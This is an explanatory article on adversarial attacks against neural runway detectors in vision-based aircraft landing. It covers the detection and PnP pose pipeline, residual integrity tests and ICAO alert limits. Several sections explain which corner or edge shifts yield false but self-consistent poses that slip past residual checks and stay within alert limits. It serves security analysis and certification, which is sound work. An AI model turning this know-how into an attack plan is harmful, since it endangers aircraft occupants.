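# Adversarial patches and altered ground markings against neural runway detection

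## How a camera and a neural network locate a runway

Vision-based landing guides an aircraft to a runway using an onboard camera and software that recognises the runway in the image. Older software followed rules that engineers wrote, but recent designs use a neural network, which is a program trained on many examples. This network, called a runway detector, takes a camera image and returns the runway's bounding box (an upright rectangle around the runway), its corner keypoints (the image coordinates of the runway's four corners), or both. Other software then works out the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway.

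A carefully chosen change to an image, or to the scene in front of the camera, can make a neural network produce the wrong output even though a person would notice little wrong. A runway detector might then miss the runway, report one where there is none, or misplace the runway's corners by a few pixels. The effect on the aircraft depends on the geometry of the approach and on everything the software does between the image and the controls.

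### The approach

On a standard instrument approach, the aircraft flies straight towards the runway on a path that slopes down at about 3 degrees. The landing surface begins at the threshold, a painted line across the runway. Next come a row of stripes, which *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) calls the piano, the runway's number and, about 300 m past the threshold, two large rectangles that mark the aiming point. The centreline runs down the middle of the runway. The touchdown zone is the stretch past the threshold where the wheels should first touch the ground. At the decision height, commonly 200 feet (61 m) on a basic instrument landing system approach, the crew must climb away unless they can see the runway or its lights.

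An aircraft on a 3-degree path to a point 305 m beyond the runway threshold is about 330 m high when it is 6,000 m short of the threshold. It descends through 61 m about 860 m before the threshold and crosses the threshold at about 16 m. At 70 metres per second, a typical airliner's approach speed, it flies the 6,000 m in under 90 seconds.

Three numbers describe the aircraft's position: the distance along the centreline, the angle to the left or right of it, and the angle of the path above the ground. Roll, pitch and yaw describe its orientation. Ducoffe and colleagues limit all six values and call the result a generic landing approach cone, with lateral angles of up to 4 degrees and vertical angles between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees.

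### Why developers want a camera

Airliners can already land themselves at suitably equipped airports, mostly with the instrument landing system (ILS), whose ground transmitters mark the centreline and descent path with radio beams. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Airbus, describes the drawbacks. Aircraft and vehicles on the ground disturb the beams, so controllers may have to keep areas around the transmitters clear, which reduces the number of aircraft that can land per hour. The newer alternative uses satellite navigation (GNSS) with corrections from a ground station. It avoids some of the ILS's problems but is vulnerable to jamming and spoofing (false satellite signals), and ionospheric disturbances make it hard to certify for the lowest visibilities.

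A camera can help locate a runway without radio beams or satellites. Airbus (2026) describes the aim of its research as "an additional and independent positioning source", which could bring automatic landing to airports without advanced ground equipment. Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas* adds that the system could also help when interference has degraded satellite navigation. Ducoffe and colleagues consider future airliners with a single pilot, who may not be able to handle every task of the final phase alone.

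The camera is most useful when satellite navigation has failed or the airport has no ILS. Those landings also have the fewest other sensors to check the camera against, which is a security weakness.

### From image to steering command

Detection starts with an image from a forward-looking camera, in which the runway can be very small. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 m wide spans about 7 pixels from 6,000 m away and about 140 from 280 m (calculated from the camera geometry). Because the approach path is shallow, the ground appears almost edge-on, and lengths along the runway shrink to roughly a twentieth of what they would be from directly above.

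*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design for runway detection, modelled on work by the Swiss company Daedalean. A first network draws a bounding box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. A second network then finds the corners and certain edge lines inside it, and the software calculates the pose from these using geometry, without machine learning. Klushyn and colleagues use a single network that outputs boxes and corners in one pass, which saves time. In the three-stage design, an attack that causes an error in the first box also changes which part of the image the second network receives.

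Each candidate box has a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for one runway, and a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster. Bougacha and colleagues also describe a simpler filter, which keeps only candidates that score above 0.5. If more than one candidate remains, the system must choose between them, and the simplest rule is to take the highest-scoring one. The choice is harder when several runways are in view. Airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues, and Airbus's images show up to three runways at once.

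A high score means the network is confident there is a runway. As Klushyn and colleagues point out, it does not measure how precisely the network has located any one corner. They address this by having the network also estimate, for each corner, how far off its prediction is likely to be and in which direction.

The corners then go into Perspective-n-Point (PnP), the calculation that recovers pose from image points whose real-world coordinates are known. It rests on a simple fact about cameras: a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the middle of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Given a trial pose, the software can predict where each corner ought to appear. PnP looks for the rotation R and position t that make the mismatch smallest. In the version that Klushyn and colleagues use, it minimises the sum over all corners k of

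(yₖ − π(Xₖ, R, t))ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (yₖ − π(Xₖ, R, t)),

where yₖ is the predicted corner, Xₖ its surveyed position, π the camera projection, and Cₖ the network's estimate of its own error at that corner. Corners that the network is unsure of count for less. Four corners give eight numbers against six unknowns, so there is a little redundancy. If the aircraft's inertial sensors supply the orientation, only three unknowns remain, and two corners can be enough.

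PnP assumes that the surveyed coordinates are correct. Bougacha and colleagues found errors in the open database they started from, usually of a few metres but sometimes more where maintenance crews had repainted the markings. Such errors would affect the position estimate even if the network were perfect. Small errors in the corners can also cause much larger errors in position, especially at long range.

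A filter, in Airbus's case an extended Kalman filter, then combines this position with data from satellite navigation, ILS, inertial sensors and the radio altimeter. The filter gives less weight to sources with higher reported uncertainty, so if the vision system's reported uncertainty is too low, its errors distort the combined estimate too much. Klushyn and colleagues found that this could happen without an attacker. On approaches to Charlotte in fog, which was unlike the conditions in the training images, their network failed in several frames, and its uncertainty estimates did not consistently reflect the failure. They conclude that the filter would give such readings too much weight, and that a safe system needs further checks.

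They also chose not to smooth the camera's output over time, because the filter is designed for independent measurements. Each vision update therefore comes from one image, and any averaging over time happens in the filter.

Finally, a guidance function compares the filtered position with the intended path and turns the difference into steering commands or a display for the pilot. The system must warn the crew before the position error passes the alert limit, the largest error that the operation allows. If the commands steer the aircraft, the camera's view changes and the chain runs again on the new image.

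### LARD and LARD 2.0

Public research on this chain relies heavily on one family of datasets. LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), released in 2023, is an open collection of images of runways as seen from an approaching aircraft. LARD 2.0 enlarged it in 2026. The table compares both with the private collection Airbus uses for training.

| | LARD (Ducoffe and colleagues) | LARD 2.0 (Bougacha and colleagues) | Airbus internal set (Klushyn and colleagues) |
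|---|---|---|---|
| Source of images | Google Earth Studio; frames from landing videos | Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane, Flight Simulator | Onboard cameras |
| Number | 14,433 for training, 2,315 for testing | About 110,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Distance | About 150 m to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 280 m to 6,000 m from the threshold | About 6,000 m down to touchdown |
| Real images | 103 (0.6 per cent) | None among the five generated sources | All |
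| Conditions | Mainly clear daylight | Fair weather | Day, dusk, dawn and night |

LARD's training images show 32 runways at 16 airports, with one runway to detect in each image. LARD 2.0 covers close to 980 runways at 260 of the world's busier airports and allows several runways per image. Its test images come from airports that are not in the training set, so a detector cannot score well by memorising places.

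YOLOv8, a standard detector, reached a mean average precision of 0.70 on the LARD 2.0 test images. This score is higher when a detector finds more of the runways and raises fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. YOLOv8 scored 0.97 when the required overlap was 0.5 and 0.81 when it was 0.75. The 0.70 is an average over a range of required overlaps, up to very strict ones.

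The 0.97 score reflects a low bar for landing. By calculation, a box of exactly the right size could sit a third of its width to one side and still pass the 0.5 test, or a seventh of its width to one side and pass at 0.75. Bougacha and colleagues tested only this first stage, not corners or pose. Their scores show that current detectors reliably find runways in rendered pictures, but are only weak evidence of how accurately an aircraft could position itself.

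When Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane, it did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from every other source, even though the runways and camera positions came from the same scenarios. A network can evidently learn features specific to one image generator. Likewise, an attack that works on rendered runways has to be shown to work on real footage before anyone can count on it there.

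### Products and flight trials

Airbus showed its Vision Landing Application at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, describing it as in the research phase and "far from commercial certification". Xataka reports that the exhibit was meant to explain the idea and that no aircraft landed with it at the fair. Airbus began this line of work in 2018 with ATTOL, a project that explored taxiing, take-off and landing by image recognition. Optimate, a current project, uses a ground vehicle fitted out like an A350 cockpit, and Euronews (2026) reports that Airbus is testing radar and lidar (laser ranging) alongside cameras. At Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, Stoschek (2025) presented landing guidance at dusk and at night, along with large-scale statistical testing and trials on the embedded computers that would run it.

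Daedalean has fallen well behind its schedule for automated landing. In an older roadmap, the company expected to have certified landing guidance as a pilot's aid in 2023 and direct control of the aircraft, for emergency landings, in 2024. By June 2025, its product closest to approval was instead a system that detects other aircraft in flight, which it expected to have certified by the end of that year (AIN, 2025). In a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Daedalean's landing system detected a runway that was not in its training set from almost 5 km away, according to Future Transport News.

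Xwing, a Californian developer of autonomous cargo aircraft, also had a runway detector. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023), Xwing and Stanford researchers searched simulated approaches for the distances and glide angles at which the detector missed the runway. They reported that this work was supplementing the FAA certification process for the aircraft's machine-learning components.

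Merlin (2026) announced that its Cessna Caravan had landed autonomously at the Oshkosh air show on 17 July 2026. Merlin did not state in the announcement whether a camera found the runway, so the landing is evidence about autonomy in general and not about runway detectors. The Merlin aircraft in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* carried the label "experimental".

Regulators are still writing the rules. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, called its joint report with Daedalean a first major step towards a process for assuring the quality of trained networks. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which Klushyn and colleagues cite among the requirements relevant to landing systems. None of these developers' or regulators' accounts describes a certified system in which a neural runway detector steers the aircraft. For now, designers and certifiers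 still have time to address attacks on such detectors.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make a network's output wrong. The change can be tiny, as a toy example shows. A detector computes its confidence as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. It reports a runway if the total exceeds 0.5, and a certain image scores 0.70. Someone who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each by a single step on the usual 255-step scale. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but together they lower it by 0.39, to 0.31. The detector no longer reports a runway, although the picture looks the same. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only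 0.004.

Real detectors are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave roughly like one when the image changes very slightly. The mathematics used to train a network can also be used to calculate how much each pixel affects the output.

The toy example is a digital attack, which changes pixel values after the camera has captured the image. Researchers can run digital attacks on stored files, which helps explain why most of the evidence on runway detectors comes from them. To use one against an aircraft, an attacker would need access to the data as it travels from the camera to the network. A physical attack changes the scene or the light reaching the camera. It might use an adversarial patch (a bounded printed or painted pattern optimised to mislead a network), altered markings, a decoy outline that the detector takes for a runway or part of one, or projected light. It needs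 no access to the aircraft's electronics, but the attacker can't control individual pixels. Distance, blur, weather and the camera's exposure all affect how the attack appears in the image, and the view changes throughout the approach. With the camera described above, a mark 5 m wide covers about 4 pixels from a kilometre away.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In safety testing, Moss and colleagues explain, black-box testers can only feed in inputs and observe outputs, while white-box testers use information about the system's internals. The same distinction applies to attackers. The toy attacker had white-box access because he knew the weights. A black-box attacker has to estimate their effect from repeated queries, or build the perturbation on a similar network and hope that it also works on the target.

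For runway detectors, white-box access is mostly limited to research models. Bougacha and colleagues have published their trained detectors, so anyone has white-box access to them. Airbus keeps its landing images private, and Ducoffe and colleagues note that Daedalean disclosed neither its networks nor its training data. An outsider attacking a commercial system would probably start with black-box access, and a result on a public detector would help only to the extent that the two networks share weaknesses.

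## How shifted corners become a wrong position

When a runway detector puts a corner in the wrong place, PnP still computes the pose that best fits all the corners. The resulting position error depends on which corners moved, in which direction, and how far away the runway is. A one-pixel shift can cause an error of less than a metre or several hundred metres.

### Range, height and lateral offset

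An ideal camera at height h looks level along a flat runway from a distance Z before the threshold. The runway has width W and length L, and the camera's focal length is f pixels. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) apply the f·X/Z rule given earlier to both vertical and sideways distances. Three features of the runway's image then give the aircraft's three position coordinates.

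Range comes from apparent width. The near edge of the runway appears w = fW/Z pixels wide, so Z = fW/w, and a small error Δw in the width changes the range by about

ΔZ ≈ Z² Δw / (fW).

Height comes from apparent length. A point on the ground appears fh/Z pixels below the horizon, so the near end of the runway sits lower in the image than the far end. The vertical gap between them is

ℓ = fh/Z − fh/(Z + L) = fhL / (Z(Z + L)).

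For a given range, height is proportional to this gap, and an error Δℓ changes it by Z(Z + L) Δℓ / (fL).

The slant of the centreline gives the aircraft's lateral offset. The line runs straight up the image when the aircraft is on the centreline. If the aircraft is x metres to one side, the near end of the line moves fx/Z pixels sideways and the far end only fx/(Z + L), so the line slants. The horizontal gap between the ends is fxL/(Z(Z + L)), the same expression as for height with x in place of h. A one-pixel error in this gap therefore shifts the estimated position sideways by as many metres as a one-pixel error in the vertical gap shifts it vertically.

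### A worked example

Suppose the runway is 45 m wide and 3,000 m long, and the aircraft is 3 km from the threshold on a 3-degree path, which puts it about 173 m up. The image is 2,448 pixels across and covers 60 degrees. The focal length is then 1,224/tan 30°, or about 2,120 pixels, and the near edge of the runway appears 2,120 × 45/3,000 ≈ 32 pixels wide.

A one-pixel error in the runway's measured width changes the estimated range by 3,000²/(2,120 × 45), or about 94 m. A one-pixel error in the measured separation between the near and far ends changes the estimated height or lateral offset by 3,000 × 6,000/(2,120 × 3,000), or about 2.8 m. As a check, a measured width of 30.8 pixels instead of 31.8 gives a range of 3,097 m, and lowering the aircraft by 2.8 m shortens the runway's apparent length from 61.2 pixels to 60.2.

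Detectors often shrink the image before processing it. The table repeats the calculation for the same view reduced to 640 pixels.

| | 2,448 pixels across | 640 pixels across |
|---|---|---|
| Focal length | 2,120 pixels | 554 pixels |
| Apparent width of the near edge | 32 pixels | 8.3 pixels |
| Apparent length, near end to far end | 61 pixels | 16 pixels |
| One pixel of error in width | 94 m along track | 361 m along track |
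| One pixel between near and far ends | 2.8 m laterally or vertically | 10.8 m laterally or vertically |

At 640 pixels the straight-line approximation is already poor. Detecting the near edge as one pixel too narrow places the aircraft about 410 m too far away, while detecting it as one pixel too wide places it about 320 m too close. In Klushyn and colleagues' work with Airbus's landing system, small image errors grew nonlinearly into position errors at long range, where the runway covers few pixels, and their linear estimate of position uncertainty became inaccurate. A system that finds the runway first and then crops the original image keeps the corners at full resolution, which avoids part of the problem.

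The errors shrink quickly as the aircraft gets closer. With the larger image, a one-pixel error in width changes the estimated distance by about 377 m at 6 km but only 10 m at 1 km. The lateral and vertical error falls from 8.5 m to 0.6 m over the same range.

An error in range also affects height. If the detector makes the near edge one pixel too narrow but leaves the runway's apparent length unchanged, the estimated range is 94 m too long and the estimated height is about 8 m too high. The correct path is 5 m higher at the longer range, so the aircraft seems to be about 3 m above the path.

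Ordinary detector errors are large enough to cause substantial position errors without an attack. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) ran a standard PnP solver on 1,000 unattacked images from LARD 2.0. With the corners from a YOLOv8-Pose detector, the median position error was about 201 m, or 5.9 per cent of the range. In the worked example, a 5.9 per cent error corresponds to about two pixels of width in the larger image, or about half a pixel in the smaller one. With the true corners, the median error was still about 70 m, which the network can't have caused. Rounded corner labels and small errors in the runway coordinates are plausible causes. An attack study that reports a position error of 200 m therefore needs to include the error without the attack.

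### When the orientation is unknown

The derivation so far assumed that the camera points level along the runway. If PnP also has to estimate the camera's orientation, it can fit a shifted corner by changing any of three rotation angles as well as the position.

When an aircraft yaws, turning its nose left or right, every part of the runway moves sideways in the image by nearly the same amount. If an attack shifts all four corners sideways by one pixel, PnP can therefore fit the shift almost perfectly with 0.027 degrees of yaw. A ten-pixel shift changes the estimated yaw by about a quarter of a degree and leaves the estimated position almost unchanged. Similarly, a uniform vertical shift mostly changes the estimated pitch.

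Roll is more troublesome because it also makes the centreline lean. At a height of 173 m, one degree of roll slants the line as much as a lateral offset of 3 m. PnP can distinguish the two because only roll tilts the runway's short edges. But the near edge is only 32 pixels wide, so one degree of roll raises one of its corners above the other by just over half a pixel. A corner error of that size is enough to make PnP return a lateral offset in place of roll, or the reverse.

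*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar confusion between pitch and movement along the track, which shift the pixels in nearly the same way when the camera faces the runway head-on. The pose is also harder to estimate when the aircraft is very low, because the runway's image flattens towards a line. The solution is then very sensitive to small changes in the corners, although standard solvers usually work if the aircraft is at least 1 degree above the ground as seen from the runway (Valentin and colleagues, 2024).

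Some designs avoid this by using another sensor. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) describes a system whose camera-based height estimates were less reliable than its other estimates. Its developers took the height from the aircraft's barometer instead and used it to improve the estimates of orientation and lateral deviation.

### Five kinds of wrong output

An attack can make the detector return nothing, a displaced box, corners that fit no pose, corners that fit a false pose, or the corners of something else.

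If the detector returns nothing, PnP has no corners and the camera provides no position. The aircraft loses a sensor, but the software can detect the loss immediately and use other instruments, if any are available. To keep their statistics complete, Theau and Ducoffe score a missed runway, or one with fewer than four corners, as a position error of 5,000 m. A study that scores misses this way could report a very large average error even though the aircraft never received a false position.

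A displaced box matters most in the three-stage design, where it also shifts the crop passed to the second network. If the crop still contains the whole runway, the second network may find the corners correctly and the position may hardly change, but if the crop cuts off one end, the network has to estimate corners that lie outside it. A detector that predicts boxes and corners together, such as YOLOv8-Pose, does not pass its box to PnP, so the box error is a poor indicator of the position error. This matters when reading attack studies because many of them measure only boxes.

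If an attack moved one corner and left the others in place, the predicted corners might not fit any pose. PnP would still return the pose that fits them best, which may be far from the true one. But the predicted corners would not match where the runway's corners should appear from that pose, and the software could check for this mismatch.

If the shifted corners fit a false pose, their geometry doesn't reveal the error. Suppose the far edge of the runway appears ten pixels sideways from its true position and the near edge doesn't move. The corners are then almost exactly where they would appear to a camera 28 m off the centreline and turned by about half a degree. This is worse for guidance than failing to detect the runway, because the false position looks like a good measurement.

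The detector may also select another object, such as a parallel runway, a taxiway or a decoy outline. Theau and Ducoffe keep only the candidate with the highest confidence and pass its corners to PnP with the surveyed coordinates of the intended runway. The estimated position can therefore jump when a change in the image gives a different candidate the highest confidence, even if no candidate's predicted corners have moved. Their mathematical guarantee of finding the worst case holds only while the same candidate ranks highest.

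The size of the jump depends on the object. A parallel runway of the same length and width would give a perfectly consistent pose, with a lateral error roughly equal to the distance between the two runways. A 60 m wide runway would look like a 45 m wide runway seen from closer, so if PnP relied on width alone, it would place a threshold 3,000 m away at 2,250 m.

### The residual test

A residual test checks whether the predicted corners are all consistent with a single possible pose of the aircraft, and it does not require the aircraft's true position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts such a test from satellite navigation, where receivers use spare satellites to detect a faulty signal.

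The network predicts each corner's location and a standard deviation, or typical error, for each coordinate. Once PnP has found the best-fitting pose, the software projects the surveyed corners into the image from that pose and measures the gaps between these points and the predicted ones. It divides each gap by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, correcting for PnP having already adjusted the pose to make the gaps small. If the sum is too large to be ordinary error, the software rejects the whole set of corners.

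The alarm threshold depends on the number of spare measurements. Four corners supply eight coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves two spare. If the errors are Gaussian and the network's standard deviations are right, the sum of the squared mismatches, measured in standard deviations, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Bruvik and colleagues allow one false alarm in 100,000, so the sum has to exceed about 23 to raise an alarm, which corresponds to a combined mismatch of 4.8 standard deviations.

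Valentin and colleagues illustrate the test with a common failure in which their network, without any attack, placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The near and far corners implied different aircraft poses, so the test rejected the prediction. To see how reliably the test detects this error, they recalculated it for all their validation images, which came from LARD, as if the network had made the same 184 m error in each. The test clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

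The result is encouraging, but it probably does not hold at every distance. In the worked example, placing the far end 184 m too close moves it down by about 2 pixels and widens it by half a pixel. A camera 5 to 6 m lower, with a slightly different pitch, would record almost the same picture, differing by only about a quarter of a pixel at each far corner. The corner networks of Valentin and colleagues had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on cropped images, so a single-frame test could not distinguish this mismatch from ordinary error. The same mistake leaves a larger mismatch closer to the runway.

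The two spare measurements left after PnP solves for the pose check very little. In a nearly head-on view, they test only whether the widths of the near and far edges correspond to a single range and whether both edges tilt by the same angle. PnP can fit almost any other change by adjusting the pose. Moving the whole far edge up, down or sideways very nearly satisfies both conditions, so PnP turns the shift into a false height or lateral offset together with a false pitch or yaw. Bruvik and colleagues state more generally that the pose estimate absorbs the part of a fault that matches a possible camera movement, and only the rest shows up in the test.

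Even a single misplaced corner can be hard to detect. In the worked example, moving one near corner sideways by 5 pixels changes the estimated range by roughly 400 to 500 m, but the best-fitting pose leaves a combined mismatch of less than 1 pixel. The far edge is only half as wide as the near one and changes slowly with range, so it gives only weak evidence against the false range.

The test also works less well as errors at different corners become more correlated. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that if the errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit a pose exactly and the fault is impossible to detect. In their 2024 paper, they report that errors in real sensor data were sometimes correlated across corners, and that estimators that ignored the correlation became overconfident. A physical change that affects a whole edge of the runway could plausibly move both corners of that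 edge together, although none of these experiments tested such a change.

Errors can also persist from frame to frame. The 2024 paper applied a Kalman filter to camera data from a real approach, using measurements at least one second apart to reduce the correlation between them. Filtering halved the estimated uncertainty in each direction. But a filter reduces random errors by averaging them, so it can't remove a shift that stays the same throughout the approach.

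The predicted standard deviations are another weak point, because they come from the same network as the corners. The system raises frequent false alarms if they are too small and misses real faults if they are too large. An attack that increased them could therefore make the residual test less sensitive, although the navigation filter would then give the camera's position less weight.

Klushyn and colleagues' system can discard corners with too much estimated uncertainty, which protects the position from obviously poor predictions. But if the orientation is unknown and the system has only four corners, discarding one leaves six measurements for six unknowns. PnP can then usually fit the remaining three corners exactly, so the residual test can't detect errors in them.

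### What known orientation adds

An aircraft's inertial sensors measure its orientation without the camera, so a change to the image cannot alter their readings. If PnP takes the orientation from these readings, four corners provide five spare measurements instead of two.

Many of the false poses described above then no longer fit the corners. Suppose again that the far edge of the runway appears shifted ten pixels to one side. With the orientation unknown, PnP returns a pose with a lateral offset of 28 m that fits all four corners. With the yaw fixed, no lateral offset fits them all. The best fit is an offset of about 6 m, which leaves mismatches of 4 pixels at each near corner and 8 pixels at each far corner. If the network's typical error is 1 pixel, these mismatches would fail the residual test by a wide margin.

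Bruvik and colleagues simulated how much knowing the orientation helps, using a larger camera image, a runway 50 m wide and corner errors of 1 pixel. They computed protection levels, which bound the position error even when the test misses a fault. At 2 km from the runway, knowing the orientation reduced the bound along the track from more than 700 m to less than 140 m. The lateral and vertical bounds, which had been between 24 and 52 m, fell to about 2.5 m and 6 m.

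These bounds cover a fault in one corner at a time. The simulation assumes that corners fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the paper notes that nobody has yet measured such failure rates for neural networks. An attack that moves two corners together violates this assumption. Under the paper's counting rule, a system that uses four corners can monitor only single-corner faults when orientation is unknown, but could monitor faults in two corners at once if orientation were known. Extra keypoints, such as points along the runway's edges, would also add spare measurements.

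Fixing the orientation makes the position estimate more sensitive to uniform shifts. PnP can no longer fit a sideways shift of all four corners by changing yaw, so part of the shift becomes a lateral position error, about 1.7 m per pixel in the worked example. The residual test can detect a large uniform shift, because a real lateral offset would move the near corners twice as far as the far ones, but a shift of a few pixels would pass.

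The orientation also has to be accurate. Even without an attack, a yaw error of 0.1 degrees is equivalent to shifting the whole image by 3.7 pixels, which would produce a lateral error of about 6 m. A slightly misaligned camera has the same effect. Klushyn and colleagues identify camera calibration errors as a separate source of position error that better corner predictions cannot remove.

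## How much position error an approach can tolerate

A position error of 10 m makes no practical difference in cruise, but at the runway threshold it can make an aircraft touch down too early. Authorities therefore set separate limits for each stage of flight. The main international source is *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2018), in which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for radio and satellite navigation aids. The figures below come from the seventh edition of Volume I, including an amendment of November 2020. Amendment 95, which applies from 26 November 2026, revises the definitions of area navigation and related terms, according to *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), a summary from Fiji's aviation authority (CAAF).

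### Accuracy, integrity and warnings

The figures in this part apply to satellite guidance for a Category I precision approach, the basic kind that takes an aircraft down to a decision height of 200 feet.

Accuracy is the error that a system stays within 95 per cent of the time. For Category I this is 16 m horizontally and 4 to 6 m vertically.

Integrity is how far users can trust a system's output, including its ability to warn them when the output is wrong. It depends on the alert limit, the largest position error the operation allows, and the time to alert, the longest the warning may take. ICAO accepts a risk of 2 in 10 million per approach that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning. The time to alert is 6 seconds, during which an aircraft at 70 metres per second flies 420 m and descends about 22 m. The aircraft takes only about 12 seconds to fly from decision height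 to the threshold.

Continuity is the ability to work without unscheduled interruptions once the approach has begun. The average risk of losing the service must not exceed 8 in a million in any 15 seconds. Availability is the share of time in which the system provides reliable information, and the requirement ranges from 99 to 99.999 per cent depending on traffic and the alternatives.

An attack that makes a runway detector miss the runway, or makes the residual test reject the runway's corners, interrupts continuity. If this happens on every approach, it also reduces availability. The crew may have to climb away, which ICAO considers a normal operation in Category I. A false position that triggers no warning is an integrity failure, which is much more dangerous.

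The continuity figure is an average over time, but the integrity requirement applies to each landing. ICAO's guidance is not to fly a particular approach if its risk is known to be too high. A developer therefore can't offset a known attack at one airport against millions of safe landings elsewhere.

An aircraft's total error is its distance from the intended path. Its two main parts are navigation error, the difference between the estimated and true positions, and steering error (flight technical error), the difference between the estimated position and the intended path. Suppose an attack makes the vision system place the aircraft on the centreline when it is 20 m to the right. The steering error is zero, so the autopilot makes no correction, but the total error is 20 m. A display using the same estimate would also show the aircraft on the centreline. Alert limits apply to navigation error,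 and touchdown limits apply to total error.

### The published limits

| Operation | Horizontal or lateral limit | Vertical or along-track limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite approach with vertical guidance, level I (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m vertically | 10 s |
| Satellite approach with vertical guidance, level II (APV-II) | 40 m | 20 m vertically | 6 s |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m vertically | 6 s |
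| Automatic landing, at touchdown | Outboard landing gear within 21 m of the centreline | Between 60 m and 823 m past the threshold | Not part of the touchdown limits |

The first three rows are ICAO's alert limits. The FAA's equivalent of the first row is LPV, a satellite approach that uses the American correction system WAAS. The FAA's *WAAS/GPS Terms and Definitions* gives the same limits for LPV, 40 m and 50 m.

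The alert limits commonly quoted for approaches to 200 feet are 40 m laterally and 35 m vertically. Both figures appear in ICAO's Category I requirements, but 35 m is the loosest vertical limit ICAO permits. A system may use a vertical limit above 10 m only after a safety analysis of its specific design.

An alert limit is also far larger than a working system's usual error. Inside GNSS's *FAA Publishes WAAS Performance Standard, LPV Approach Procedures* reports that when the FAA published the standard, no vertical error above 12 m had been observed in WAAS's operational history.

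The touchdown limits come from EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, in Issue 2 of its *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022). EASA notes that the lateral limit is based on a runway 45 m wide, so it leaves 1.5 m between the outboard gear and the runway edge. If the outboard wheels are 5 m from the middle of the aircraft, the aircraft can be at most 16 m off the centreline. Those 16 m have to cover gusts and steering error as well as navigation error.

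An applicant must show that touchdowns outside these limits are improbable both when all the variables follow their expected distributions and when any one variable takes its most critical value while the others vary as expected. Deliberate attacks fit this scheme poorly, because an attacker's choices don't follow a distribution and may change several variables at once.

An aircraft 40 m off the centreline would miss a 45 m wide runway, so the 40 m limit cannot be a touchdown tolerance. The Category I limits are meant for approaches where a pilot sees the runway at decision height and corrects the path by eye. A camera system that lands the aircraft itself has no such correction, so it has to meet limits much closer to those for touchdown.

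### Where 10 m and 35 m come from

ICAO derived the 10 m limit from the instrument landing system (ILS). It considered how far the ILS descent path could move at decision height before the ground monitors reacted, and required satellite guidance to do no worse.

The 35 m limit comes from a study of obstacle clearance. Analysts assumed a constant vertical error of 35 m, up or down, and found that the aircraft would still clear obstacles during the approach and the climb away. They also assumed that the crew would take the decision altitude from a barometric altimeter, which the error would not affect. ICAO stresses that the study covered only obstacle clearance, and that systems using the larger limit must not produce sustained errors of that size. The additional monitors in these systems have to keep guidance at least as good as that of an ILS.

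An attack that keeps the estimated height 30 m too high all the way down would therefore stay inside the 35 m limit but violate the conditions that make the limit acceptable. ICAO's guidance on what pilots face when they look up at decision height is more useful for judging such a steady error. The table compares this guidance with the camera example from the previous section, which used a 2,448-pixel image and a 3,000 m runway. Each calculated pixel figure is the error in the runway's apparent length that would produce the corresponding height error if the range were correct.

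| Height error | Consequence expected by ICAO | Pixels, 3,000 m from the threshold | Pixels, at decision height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 m | Comparable to a Category I ILS | Up to 1.4 | Up to 8 |
| 4 to 10 m | A safe landing or a climb away | 1.4 to 3.5 | 8 to 19 |
| 10 to 15 m | Touchdown may suffer and crew workload may rise | 3.5 to 5.3 | 19 to 29 |
| Over 15 m | Significantly smaller safety margin in some configurations | Over 5.3 | Over 29 |

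Reducing the image to 640 pixels shrinks all the pixel figures by a factor of 3.8. An error of less than 1.5 pixels is then enough to cause a height error of 15 m at 3,000 m.

One way ICAO accepts to justify an alert limit above 10 m is to show that, without faults, the height error stays below 4 m for 95 per cent of the time and exceeds 10 m in fewer than one approach in 10 million. When failures are included, the probability of an error above 15 m must be below 1 in 100,000.

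### Tolerance shrinks towards touchdown

As an aircraft descends, it has less room beneath it and less time to correct an error. ICAO's horizontal alert limit falls from 7.4 km over the ocean to 1.85 km near an airport, 556 m on a non-precision approach (one without precise vertical guidance) and 40 m on the approaches in the table above.

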